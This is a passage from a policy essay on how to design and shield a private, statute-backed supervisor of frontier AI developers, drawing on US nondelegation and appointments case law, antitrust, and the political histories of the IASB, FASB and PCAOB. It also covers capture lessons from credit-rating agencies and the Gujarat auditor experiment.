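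The court ruled narrowly, allowing FINRA to continue its proceedings against Alpine without deciding whether FINRA's hearing officers should count as government officers. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. FINRA can therefore still discipline brokers, but its legal position is weak if it tries to put a firm out of business before a government agency has reviewed the case.

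#### The horse-racing cases

Appeals courts agree that the horse-racing authority may write rules now that the FTC can change them, but disagree about whether it may enforce them. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three nearby states, upheld its enforcement powers in December 2025. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck them down on 11 June 2026.

Duncan (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, held that the private horseracing authority was enforcing the law. It can investigate, search, charge and fine people before the FTC has any say, and he held that each of these steps is already law enforcement. He compared the arrangement to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, with the police reviewing the fines afterwards, where anyone would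 say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law. Someone who settles with the authority early may never reach the FTC's review.

The numbers support part of this argument, because they show that the private body's decision was usually the last one. SCOTUSblog reported in 2024 that, by Texas's count, the authority had issued more than 2,000 safety rulings and taken more than 375 doping actions, while an FTC judge had reviewed penalties in 13 cases. By June 2026 the authority listed 3,307 rulings. Most may have been minor or correct, so the low number of reviews does not show that the FTC would have changed many of them.

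The Trump administration is defending the law. In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) give the example of a jockey accused of using the whip too often. The authority watches a video of the race and imposes a penalty, and the FTC can then watch the same video and reach its own decision. Sauer and colleagues argue that the authority has in effect only made a recommendation. Because the challengers attack the whole law rather than one penalty, they have to show that it is invalid in every application, so one lawful example is enough to defeat them.

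Sauer and colleagues also point to a December 2025 rule that requires the authority to get the FTC's approval before issuing a subpoena or bringing a civil enforcement suit. The authority says it has never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction. Duncan had already rejected the idea that such rules could save the law, because Congress gave these powers to the authority and an agency cannot take them away. The administration may have the better argument about the test for striking down a whole statute, but Duncan describes more realistically what happens to a trainer who cannot work during a long appeal.

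The dispute was unresolved when the Congressional Research Service wrote about it on 8 September 2026. The administration and the authority had asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision, and the losing side in the Sixth Circuit had filed its own petition. The Fifth Circuit had put its ruling on hold in the meantime. A third appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, had sided with the authority in 2024, but the Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider. FBT Gibbons reported in July that the Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled again.

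No court appears to have applied *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June decision on the president's power to dismiss agency heads, to a private body of this kind. The Fifth Circuit ruled 18 days before that decision. *Slaughter* still affects these bodies indirectly, because it changes who controls their supervisors. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the decision almost certainly ends protection from dismissal at FERC too.

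#### Outside the United States

Other legal systems set different limits on giving authority to private bodies. The British Parliament could give a private body power over AI developers by an ordinary statute. The EU has a doctrine similar to the American one. In *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958), its Court of Justice ruled that the authority running the European coal and steel market could not give private bodies broad discretion, though it could give them narrowly defined tasks under supervision. An international consortium might therefore need different powers in different places, even if it applied the same tests everywhere.

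### Why stronger powers invite more interference

The more a private body can force a developer to do, the more control the law requires the government to keep. A private body needs no government control to publish a standard. If its rules bind American companies, an agency must be able to reject them and probably to change them. If it punishes companies, the agency needs real power over the punishment and may need to act before the most destructive penalties take effect. After *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the officials who hold this control, so the powers that make the body effective also give politicians a way to interfere with it.

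The problem is clearest when the body orders a developer not to release a new model, for example because the body's tests found that the model would help a novice make a dangerous virus.

A court might object if the order takes effect immediately and the agency reviews it later. A developer delayed by a few months could lose its lead over competitors, and winning later would not restore it. Alpine made a similar complaint, though releasing a product late is much less serious than going out of business. Under Duncan's reasoning, the government's review would come after the body had enforced the law. The Sixth Circuit would probably be satisfied if the agency could suspend the order and decide the case afresh.

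It would be legally safer for the body to recommend a halt and for an agency official to order it. But the official could then protect a favoured developer by not issuing the order, without anyone having to alter the finding or explain the inaction.

A better design would have the statute itself prohibit developers from releasing a frontier model without a certificate from the body. A developer refused a certificate could appeal immediately to the agency, which would have perhaps two weeks to decide and would have to publish its reasons, leaving out dangerous technical details. If the agency did nothing, the model would stay unreleased, so an official who wanted to help a favoured developer would have to overrule the evaluators openly. The agency would still have the final decision, as *Consumers' Research* requires, although no court has approved this arrangement for AI.

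This design works less well for a model already on the market. If evaluators discover a serious danger after release, two weeks is a long time to wait, and the government would probably need its own power to withdraw the model immediately. Officials could abuse that power in an emergency, when outsiders have the least time to check their reasons.

The design also does little to protect a developer that officials dislike. Thomas would let the supervising agency enforce the rules directly, partly because giving a private body exclusive enforcement powers would raise constitutional problems. The agency could then pursue a company that the private body had cleared. The government might not even need the body's rules, since the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's models offline in June. A private supervisor is therefore better at exposing favouritism towards a developer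 than at preventing the government from punishing one.

#### Control over decisions and control over people

The Fifth Circuit's comparison of the horse-racing authority with FINRA is awkward for advocates of independence. Duncan found that the SEC controls FINRA much more strongly than the FTC controls the authority. The SEC can enforce the rules itself, withdraw FINRA's recognition and remove its directors for cause, whereas only the authority's own board can remove the authority's directors. Duncan counted this against the authority, but Thomas proposes the same protection for an AI supervisor's board because it keeps the president from dismissing its members.

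This does not necessarily defeat Thomas's proposal, which gives the agency several powers that the FTC lacks. Duncan also accepted that the horse-racing authority could write rules even though the FTC does not appoint its board, because the FTC has the final say on their content. (He declined to say whether FINRA's arrangement is constitutional.) Advocates could therefore try to give the government more control over the body's decisions in exchange for less control over its people. This would make government influence easier to see, because overruling a decision leaves a record that a developer or a journalist can examine, while a board member who fears dismissal may change a vote without anyone noticing.

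### Whether board members could become removable officers

A private board would lose much of its purpose if courts decided that its members were "Officers of the United States". Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president, a court or the head of a government department must appoint such officers. The president could then probably claim the power to dismiss them under *Slaughter*.

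A body that is called private can still be part of the government for constitutional purposes. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, this way because Congress had created it by a special law to pursue government goals and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

Duncan applied the same test to the horse-racing authority and found it private. Its founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the law, and the government has no role in choosing its directors. By contrast, the courts treat the board that oversees American auditors as part of the government because the SEC appoints its members. An AI consortium would therefore be more likely to count as private if its founders set it up before the statute passed and the government never chose most of its board.

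That advice is in tension with Thomas's suggestion that Congress could name the first independent governors. Naming them once would not give the government permanent power over appointments, but it would make the body look more like Congress's creation. A private selection committee would carry less risk.

Another approach would be more dangerous for a consortium. In a 2007 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that anyone with significant and continuing government authority could be an officer, even someone outside the government. Duncan said that only the Supreme Court could replace the *Lebron* test with this one. If it did, people who could block AI models would be obvious candidates for officer status.

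The other approach comes from a second Amtrak case, in 2015. The Supreme Court again found that Amtrak was part of the government, but also considered how far politicians defined its mission, supervised its budget and controlled its work. The Congressional Research Service notes that some courts now use this broader test. If the government has too much control over a private supervisor, a court using this test may decide that the supervisor belongs to the government and that its board members are officers. But if the government has too little control, the supervisor's powers may violate the private nondelegation doctrine.

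Nobody knows exactly how much government control is too much. Even the horse-racing authority submits its budget to the government and is subject to an FTC oversight rule. The government would probably control an AI supervisor more closely because the industry is so important, and the supervisor's opponents could use both arguments.

### Antitrust

A mandate can also protect developers from antitrust liability when they cooperate. American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers can usually write a technical standard together, but an agreement to delay their best products would look much more like a cartel restricting supply, even if its purpose was safety.

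Developers already face this risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The claim looks difficult to prove, because competitors can hold the same opinion without agreeing to act on it. Even a weak lawsuit can be expensive, though, and it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage meetings between rivals.

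Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, depending on the work. Companies that compare methods for detecting hacking attempts run a much smaller antitrust risk than companies that agree on when to release their next models.

Ball suggests that developers could share safety information through a government or private intermediary. That could help if the intermediary removed commercial secrets and prevented companies from discussing prices or release dates. It would not guarantee protection, because competitors can also form a cartel through an intermediary.

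A statute that exempts specific kinds of cooperation could remove most of the doubt, and Thomas wants one. Courts sometimes infer an exemption that Congress did not write. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that stockbrokers' fixed commissions, which would have been ordinary price-fixing in most other industries, were immune from antitrust law because the SEC supervised them.

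States can also shield private cooperation from antitrust law, but only if they supervise it. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), dentists who controlled an official licensing board had used it to drive cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. The Supreme Court denied the board immunity because the state did not actively supervise it. An AI supervisor controlled by developers in California or New York could have the same problem. Antitrust law, too, generally gives private bodies more protection when the government has more control.

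Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president organise industry for national defence, until Congress legislates. The law allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those competitors a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The Trump administration used it in 2020 to coordinate companies supplying medical equipment during the pandemic. Thomas thinks developers could use such an agreement to form an early version of the supervisor and write testing guidelines for the government to approve.

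Such an agreement could be made much faster than legislation, but it would give the executive branch a large role. The president has to find that a threat to national defence justifies the agreement. The attorney general has to find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials oversee the companies' meetings. The agreement would not compel a developer to join or give the new body power to stop a release. Officials could end it early, so the companies' freedom to keep cooperating would depend on the administration, even though the body was supposed to be independent of it.

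## Protecting the body from governments

American law requires the government to keep some control over a private supervisor's decisions, so the supervisor's statute has to make that control hard to abuse. The statute can set who joins the board, how long members stay, who may dismiss them, who approves the budget, how far the supervising agency can rewrite rules, and what the body must publish. Each safeguard blocks one or two of the ways politicians interfere, but officials can get around all of them. The best evidence of how they do this comes from three accounting bodies that governments have pressured since 2008.

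### Choosing the board

Officials who can choose a board's members rarely need to dismiss them. In Thomas's design, a nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, and the board itself would fill the seat. This would keep officials from choosing members, except on the first board, which has no existing board to appoint it. Whoever dominates that first choice could influence the board for decades, because the first independent governors would help to choose their successors. One of Thomas's two suggestions is to leave the first choice to a committee of industry, agency, civil-society and political representatives. The statute could reduce the risk by adopting this suggestion and giving no group a majority on the committee.

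Under Thomas's plan, the agency could veto a candidate, but candidates would not need its confirmation. A candidate would therefore take the seat if officials did nothing. If confirmation were required, officials could keep the seat empty by doing nothing, and nobody would have to explain why.

Officials could still abuse a veto by rejecting one candidate after another until the committee proposed someone they liked. A statute could limit the number of vetoes for each seat, set a deadline of perhaps 30 days and require published reasons. But an official could avoid publishing reasons by privately warning the committee that a certain candidate would be rejected.

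### How long terms have to be

Long, staggered terms are meant to stop one president from filling most of the board. If seats expire evenly over terms of L years, a president who serves four years and fills every seat that expires replaces 4/L of the board. These appointees fall short of a majority only if 4/L is at most one half, so terms must last at least eight years. With eight-year terms, the president fills half the seats, which is enough to block decisions but not to make them.

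On a board with 12 seats, the numbers are:

| Length of term | Seats expiring each year | Seats a president fills in four years | Seats left from before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 years | 2.4 | 9 or 10 | 2 or 3 |
| 6 years | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 years | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 years | 1 | 4 | 8 |

If the government appointed members to terms only slightly longer than four years, the minimum that Thomas asks for, a president could still fill most of the seats. Preventing a two-term president from doing so would require 16-year terms, slightly longer than the 14-year terms of Federal Reserve governors.

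The formula also holds only if nobody leaves early. If 5% of members resign each year and the president fills their seats too, the share of the old board that remains after four years is (1 − 4/L) × 0.95⁴. With eight-year terms, that share is about 41%, and keeping it above half would require terms of more than ten years.

### Dismissal and the empty chair

A president who can appoint members and dismiss them at will can replace all 12 on the first day, however long their terms are. If the president can appoint members but not dismiss them, staggered six-year terms keep the president's appointees from becoming a majority until the fourth year.

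A president with only a veto cannot appoint anyone to the board. But a president who wanted no supervision could veto every candidate, leaving eight of the 12 seats empty by the end of the term. If the board needed seven members present to act, it would stop working after three years, when the sixth seat emptied.

A selective veto could be worse. Suppose the board has seven independent governors and five from the industry, the kind of margin Thomas recommends. An official friendly to developers could approve every industry candidate and veto every independent one. Once three independent seats were empty, probably in the third year, the industry would have a five-to-four majority, and political interference would have led to capture.

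The simplest remedy is to let members stay until their successors take office, so that vetoing a successor keeps the old member in place. This works only if the government does not make the appointments. Otherwise, a new administration can easily replace members who have outstayed their terms at any time.

The strongest protection against dismissal is Thomas's rule that only the board can remove its members. A majority of the board could abuse this rule to expel a dissenter, so the statute should list the permitted grounds for removal and require more than a bare majority. Officials can also pressure members through the members' other jobs. A member who teaches at a university that depends on federal grants might resign even if no one uses a formal power of removal.

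### Money, edits and publication

An agency that approves a body's budget can punish the body without changing its members or rules. Thomas would give the agency this power, but the statute would set upper and lower limits on the levy that funds the body, as a percentage of spending on computing power. The lower limit would stop officials from defunding the body, but they could still object to particular items, such as evaluators' salaries or an expensive testing programme, until the body dropped the work that annoyed them. It would be safer to let the agency accept or reject only the total, and to carry over the previous year's budget if the agency rejected the new one.

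Limits on the agency's edits are meant to stop officials from changing the supervisor's decisions by rewriting its rules. Thomas would also open the agency's requests for new rules to public comment, so everyone could see what officials had asked for. However, an agency that has to approve every rule can keep rejecting drafts until the supervisor works out what the agency wants. The statute could at least forbid the agency to edit the result of a test on a particular model. On appeal, the agency might still allow the developer to release the model, but the evaluators' finding would remain on the record.

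None of the American plans covers a duty to publish findings in much detail, though officials have already paused public reports from the government's own testing centre. Such a duty would require the body to publish each result by a fixed date unless an official ordered it in writing to withhold it. If the body also published every company's results in the same form, outsiders could more easily notice selective enforcement.

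The obvious way for officials to avoid this duty to publish is to use secrecy law, because a private body cannot publish what the government has classified. The body could still publish its verdict without the method, state how many reports officials had withheld, and send the full versions to committees in Congress. Officials could also persuade the body not to run an awkward test, so that there would be no finding to suppress. Publishing the testing plan in advance and keeping a public log of officials' contacts with the body about pending cases would make that harder. But officials could still bargain with a developer without telling the body.

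A publication duty can allow some weaknesses to be disclosed later. The body that oversees American auditors publishes its inspection reports, but the law keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. A similar delay would suit a flaw in a developer's security, but would be much harder to justify for a dangerous ability in a model already in use.

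### Two accounting boards give way

Accountants' professional bodies set up an international standards committee in London in 1973. Gadinis describes it as a club that reformed only after the SEC refused to recognise its rules. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which is Gadinis's model for an AI standards board, replaced the committee in 2001, and a separate foundation took over fundraising. No government could appoint or dismiss the board's members.

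The financial crisis tested this arrangement seven years later. Banks had to use current market prices to value many of the assets they traded, so when prices collapsed in 2008, their reported profits fell. In rare circumstances, American rules let banks reclassify such assets so that they were no longer valued at market prices. International rules did not, and European leaders complained that this put their banks at a disadvantage. On 7 October the EU's finance ministers called for equal treatment.

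The IASB issued the change on 13 October. According to a KPMG briefing printed in The Philippine Star (2008), the board completed it in about a week and published no draft for comment, because the foundation's trustees had allowed it to suspend its normal procedure. Compliance Week reported that David Tweedie, the board's chair, almost resigned because of pressure from European politicians. According to a European Commission announcement carried by Mondo Visione (2008), the change fully achieved what the ministers had asked for. The change applied from the third quarter, so banks could use it for losses they had already suffered. Of 219 European banks that followed international standards, about a third used it extensively in their 2008 accounts and so avoided substantial losses.

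The EU could put pressure on the IASB without dismissing anyone. An international accounting standard becomes law in the EU only after the Commission endorses it, and the Commission had already left out parts of the same standard in 2004. If it had done so again, the IASB would have lost control of its rules in its most important market.

The request itself was defensible, since the rules did differ from American ones and a standard-setter may properly want to remove such a difference. The procedure is stronger evidence of interference. The ministers wanted a result within days to help troubled banks, and the board gave up the consultation that might have exposed problems. Compliance Week later reported that accounting experts had found a flaw in the new rule and that the board was planning to fix it.

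The board was firmer the next time. IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008) records that in late October the Commission asked for three more changes before the end of the year. John Hill, a board member, responded to the episode by promising that the board would change nothing further without its full procedure, according to The Accountant. He said that companies, analysts and auditors had told the board "loud and clear" that they wanted consultation. Their complaints gave the board a reason to resist that it didn't have two weeks earlier.

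In January 2009 the foundation created a monitoring board of public authorities, including the SEC, the European Commission and Japan's financial regulator. The SEC had set better accountability and more secure funding as milestones towards a possible American switch to international standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy. IAS Plus' *Monitoring Board* describes how the board approves the foundation's trustees and oversees their work, while the trustees appoint the people who write the standards. This influence is less direct than the veto over appointments that Gadinis describes, but somewhat broader.

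The extra layer gives some protection, because an official who disliked a standard would have to change the trustees, wait for them to change the board, and get the other authorities to agree. It would have done little in October 2008, though, because the EU's leverage came from its power to endorse standards, which it kept.

#### The American board

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules for American companies. It is private, and the trustees of a private foundation appoint its members. The SEC recognises the FASB's standards as binding.

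At a House hearing on 12 March 2009, members of both parties told FASB's chair, Robert Herz, to relax the rules on valuing assets at market prices. The subcommittee's chair, Paul Kanjorski, warned that Congress would act if the board did not. A bill before the House would have put accounting standards under a new board of federal officials. Herz agreed to produce guidance within three weeks. FASB published its proposals on 17 March, took comments for about two weeks, and voted on 2 April. One change gave banks more room for judgement in valuing assets that hardly anyone was trading. Another, which passed by three votes to two, kept part of the losses on debt securities out of reported earnings.

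Unlike the IASB, FASB did consult, but two weeks was too short to do so thoroughly, and everybody knew what Congress wanted. FASB's supporters could argue that the crisis had exposed a real problem, because a market price means little when nobody is buying. They may be right, but that does not explain why the board had to solve the problem in three weeks.

FASB lost an older dispute over employee stock options, then won it a decade later. In 1993 the board proposed that companies count the options they give employees as an expense, which would have reduced many technology companies' reported profits. In 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the idea, the SEC's chair urged the board to retreat, and it did. FASB later tried again. In July 2004 the House voted 312 to 111 for a bill to weaken the new rule, but the Senate did not pass it, and FASB adopted the rule that December.

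By then, accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom had made the companies' case harder to defend, and influential senators opposed the bill. Congress had also given FASB compulsory funding in 2002, so companies could no longer threaten to stop their donations. This funding probably helped but cannot have been decisive, because FASB still had it when it gave way in 2009.

### The audit overseer

After the same scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the firms that audit public companies. It writes auditing standards, inspects firms and punishes them with fines of up to $15 million and permanent bans. The PCAOB closely resembles the proposed AI supervisors. Congress made it a private nonprofit corporation, modelled it on self-regulatory organisations, and let it pay far more than the government does. But the SEC appoints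 its five members, approves its budget and standards, and can change its penalties.

The PCAOB's members serve staggered five-year terms, and at first the SEC could dismiss them only for serious misconduct or for failing to enforce the rules. A small Nevada audit firm, Beckstead and Watts, challenged this protection after the PCAOB criticised its work and began an investigation. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the challengers on this point. Both sides assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause, so two layers of protection separated the president from the PCAOB's members. The Court held that this double protection was unconstitutional and let the SEC dismiss the members at will.

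The Court left the rest of the PCAOB in place. The government had argued that the SEC could already control the PCAOB through the board's budget and powers, but the Court replied that the SEC could not supervise individual members this way if it "must destroy the Board in order to fix it". The case did not settle how private a body must be to avoid this rule, because both sides agreed that the PCAOB was part of the government. The Court noted that directors of private self-regulatory organisations had similar protection from dismissal, but did not strike down that protection.

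#### A new board for each administration

By convention, PCAOB members had usually served two terms, or at least finished the one they had. That ended at the end of 2017, when Jay Clayton, President Trump's first-term SEC chair, replaced the whole board, according to *SEC Removes PCAOB Chairman Duhnke, Seeks to Fill All Board Member Positions* (Ho, 2021). Clayton hardly needed the power to dismiss anyone, because one of the five seats was vacant, two members had stayed on after their terms expired, and another had two months left.

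The Biden administration's SEC used the power openly. On 4 June 2021 it dismissed the PCAOB's chair, William Duhnke, and announced that it would seek candidates for all five seats, although the remaining members' terms ran until 2023, 2024 and 2025. Senators and progressive groups had lobbied for this because they thought Duhnke was too friendly to audit firms. A former board member had also complained that the board ignored investors.

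Two Republican commissioners, Peirce and Roisman (2021), objected in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce and Commissioner Roisman on The Commission’s Actions*, warning that replacing the members with every administration would defeat the purpose of staggered terms and expose the PCAOB to "the vicissitudes of politics". They had a point, but staggered five-year terms would not have protected the board for long. One seat was already vacant and others were due to expire in October 2022 and October 2023, so the SEC would have filled a majority within about two and a half years without dismissing anyone.

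Thomas's rule that only a board can remove its own members would have kept Duhnke in office whether or not his critics were right. If the PCAOB was drifting towards capture, as they claimed, the rule would have blocked the remedy, which was to dismiss its chair. If they were wrong, it would have stopped the SEC from punishing a chair for being a Republican with a different philosophy.

The pattern continued under Trump's second administration. The SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, pushed out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025. On 30 January 2026 the SEC named four new board members and kept one. Ho (2026) reports in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* that two of the members they replaced left before their terms ended. Peirce was still an SEC commissioner, and the PCAOB's new chair, the retired audit partner Demetrios Logothetis, thanked her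 by name for the appointment.

Two of the new members already held posts in the administration. Mark Calabria worked at the White House budget office, and Kyle Hauptman, who joined in August, led the credit union regulator. Richard Chambers, a former head of the Institute of Internal Auditors, was pleasantly surprised by how experienced the new board was. But he also called firing members almost "a rite of passage for each new SEC chair", according to CFO Brew's *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members* (2026).

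#### The budget as a lever

Sarbanes-Oxley lets the PCAOB pay salaries comparable to the private sector's. In July 2025 Atkins said he expected the SEC to consider members' pay when reviewing the next budget. The board voted unanimously in December to cut its 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. Ho (2025), in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*, reports that the cut reduced the chair's pay by 52%, from $672,676 to about $323,000, and other members' pay by 42%. The SEC approved the budget in January, and Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, called it "an initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission".

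There are innocent reasons for these cuts. Atkins had objected to the salaries since at least 2007, and the PCAOB had regularly spent less than its budget. Nobody has shown that the SEC used money to change an inspection. But the case shows how easily an agency can weaken a power that a statute grants. The SEC only had to tell the board what it would approve, and Congress did not have to repeal the salary provision. An AI supervisor that needs to pay engineers about $1 million a year, as Thomas estimates, would be more exposed to this than the PCAOB.

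#### The attempt to abolish it

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to transfer the PCAOB's work to the SEC within a year and end the fees that fund the PCAOB. They put the plan into President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which the House passed on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The Senate can pass such a budget bill by a simple majority, but its rules restrict provisions that are not really about the budget. On 19 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on these rules, decided that this restriction applied to the PCAOB plan, so it would need 60 votes. Flook (2025) judged that requirement almost certainly unworkable in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate*, and the Senate removed the plan.

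The PCAOB survived because of a rule about budget bills. Its defenders doubted that the SEC could take over its inspections without a fall in quality. The SEC had set aside up to $100 million for the job, a quarter of what the PCAOB was spending. But these arguments might not have saved the PCAOB if a simple majority had been enough to abolish it.

The PCAOB survived but has changed course. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that in June 2026 the board proposed rescinding some quality-control rules from 2024, including one that required the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their controls. In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. It has since approved a strategy for 2026 to 2030 and a 2027 budget of $350 million, about 12%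 below 2025's. As of late November, the budget still needed SEC approval, according to Umesh (2026), *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

Most of this is political direction rather than interference. The Trump administration wants lighter regulation, the Biden administration wanted stricter regulation, and each appointed people who agreed with it. No public evidence shows that either administration changed the result of a particular firm's inspection. Such swings would still be a problem for an AI supervisor, because part of the case for independence is that the rules would not reverse at every election. Limits on the SEC's edits would not have helped, since the new members are rewriting the rules themselves.

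### Why some held and others yielded

Protection from dismissal partly explains how well these bodies resisted government pressure. The SEC could appoint and remove the PCAOB's members, and the PCAOB changed direction with each administration. No government had that power over the two accounting boards, and their members stayed in office throughout, but the boards still gave way on the rules that governments cared about most.

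How easily the threat could be carried out seems to matter more in those cases. The European Commission could have refused on its own to endorse a standard. In 2004, FASB's opponents needed both the House and the Senate but had only the House. Congress did not pass a law against FASB in 2009 either, but its threat to do so was believable in the middle of a banking crisis. The PCAOB's opponents failed when they needed 60 votes in the Senate. A supervisor with a statutory mandate therefore has an advantage over one that depends on a procurement rule or an executive agreement, which a president can withdraw without Congress.

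This evidence also weakens Gadinis's case for a standards board backed by so many governments that none could abolish it alone. In 2008 one large user was enough to make the IASB change a rule, because the IASB could not risk losing that user. The United States would have at least as much leverage over an AI standards board, since most of the leading developers are American.

Following set procedures gave the boards some protection. Consultation gives a crisis time to ease, and it brings in people who will object. The IASB lost both benefits because its trustees could waive consultation at a politician's request. An AI supervisor will sometimes need to act within days, so its statute could not require months of consultation for every rule. It could allow emergency rules that tighten safety requirements and expire after perhaps 90 days, while requiring full consultation for any rule that relaxes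 them. Officials who wanted to help a developer quickly would have to overrule the body in public or change the law. The drawback is that a mistaken test might keep a harmless model off the market for months while the body consults on relaxing it.

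## Protecting the body from the companies it supervises

Keeping politicians off a supervisor's board does nothing to stop the supervised companies from influencing it, and may make that easier. Capture, in which a supervisor gradually comes to serve those companies, rarely involves bribery. A supervisor's staff talk to the companies every week, rely on them for information and often hope to work for them one day, but they rarely hear from the public.

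Government agencies also drift toward the industries they supervise, but they have some protection: taxes can fund them, the law lets them demand documents, and a new administration can dismiss a head who has become too friendly with the industry. A private body has none of these protections unless its statute provides substitutes. AI developers are also in an unusually strong position because they have the money, employ most of the people who can test a frontier model well, and decide who gets access to one. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, evaluators given access must also sign non-disclosure agreements.

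### Rating agencies before 2008

Credit-rating agencies are private companies that grade how likely a bond is to be repaid. Investors once paid for the grades, but since the 1970s bond sellers have mostly paid. A bank that had bundled thousands of mortgages into a bond could choose which agency graded it, and if that agency was strict, the bank could take its next bond to a competitor. Governments had meanwhile given the grades official weight by writing them into rules on what banks and funds could safely hold.

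The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the securities it had given that rating in 2006.

Some of this was honest error, since the agencies' models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. But there is evidence that money mattered too. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies' grades for the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The gap between the grades was wider when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

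In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to bonds, so that sellers could no longer shop around for favorable ratings. The final law told the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. But Duflo and colleagues had already begun testing a similar idea on factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

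Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit yearly reports from outside auditors, who visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. The rules were strict on paper, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, but the factory chose and paid the auditor. Audits often cost less than the required measurements would have, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

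Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system in 2009 and 2010 for a random half of 473 factories in and around Gujarat's two largest cities. The other half kept the old arrangement. The new one had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). That was nearly twice the usual price and enough to cover an honest audit.
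- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

The old system was very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, while re-checks found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

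The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the factories in the new one, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the research network behind the study, gives the fall as 28%. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the 0.21 estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves it. The fall came mostly from water pollution and from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the behavior of the regulator, which seldom threatened to close a factory slightly over a limit but usually threatened closure or cut off the power when a reading was more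 than ten times the limit.

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the other parts would work well alone. For instance, an auditor who earns more but faces no re-checks can simply keep the extra money.

In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits whom. Factories now pay a fixed fee for the audit. This suggests an industry can fund its own inspection if no company can choose the inspector or vary the fee, although the experiment tested only the central pool.

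### From factories to AI models

AI auditing has the same conflict of interest. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would bar a large developer from making an auditor's pay depend on the result, and would bar either from having a financial interest in the other. But the developer would still choose the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract would have much the same reason to be lenient as auditors in Gujarat had before the experiment.

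Random assignment should carry over to AI supervision, with some changes. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas only a few organisations can test a frontier model well. One or two of those may have a conflict of interest with any given developer. Learning a developer's systems also takes months, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors have to learn a client's business.

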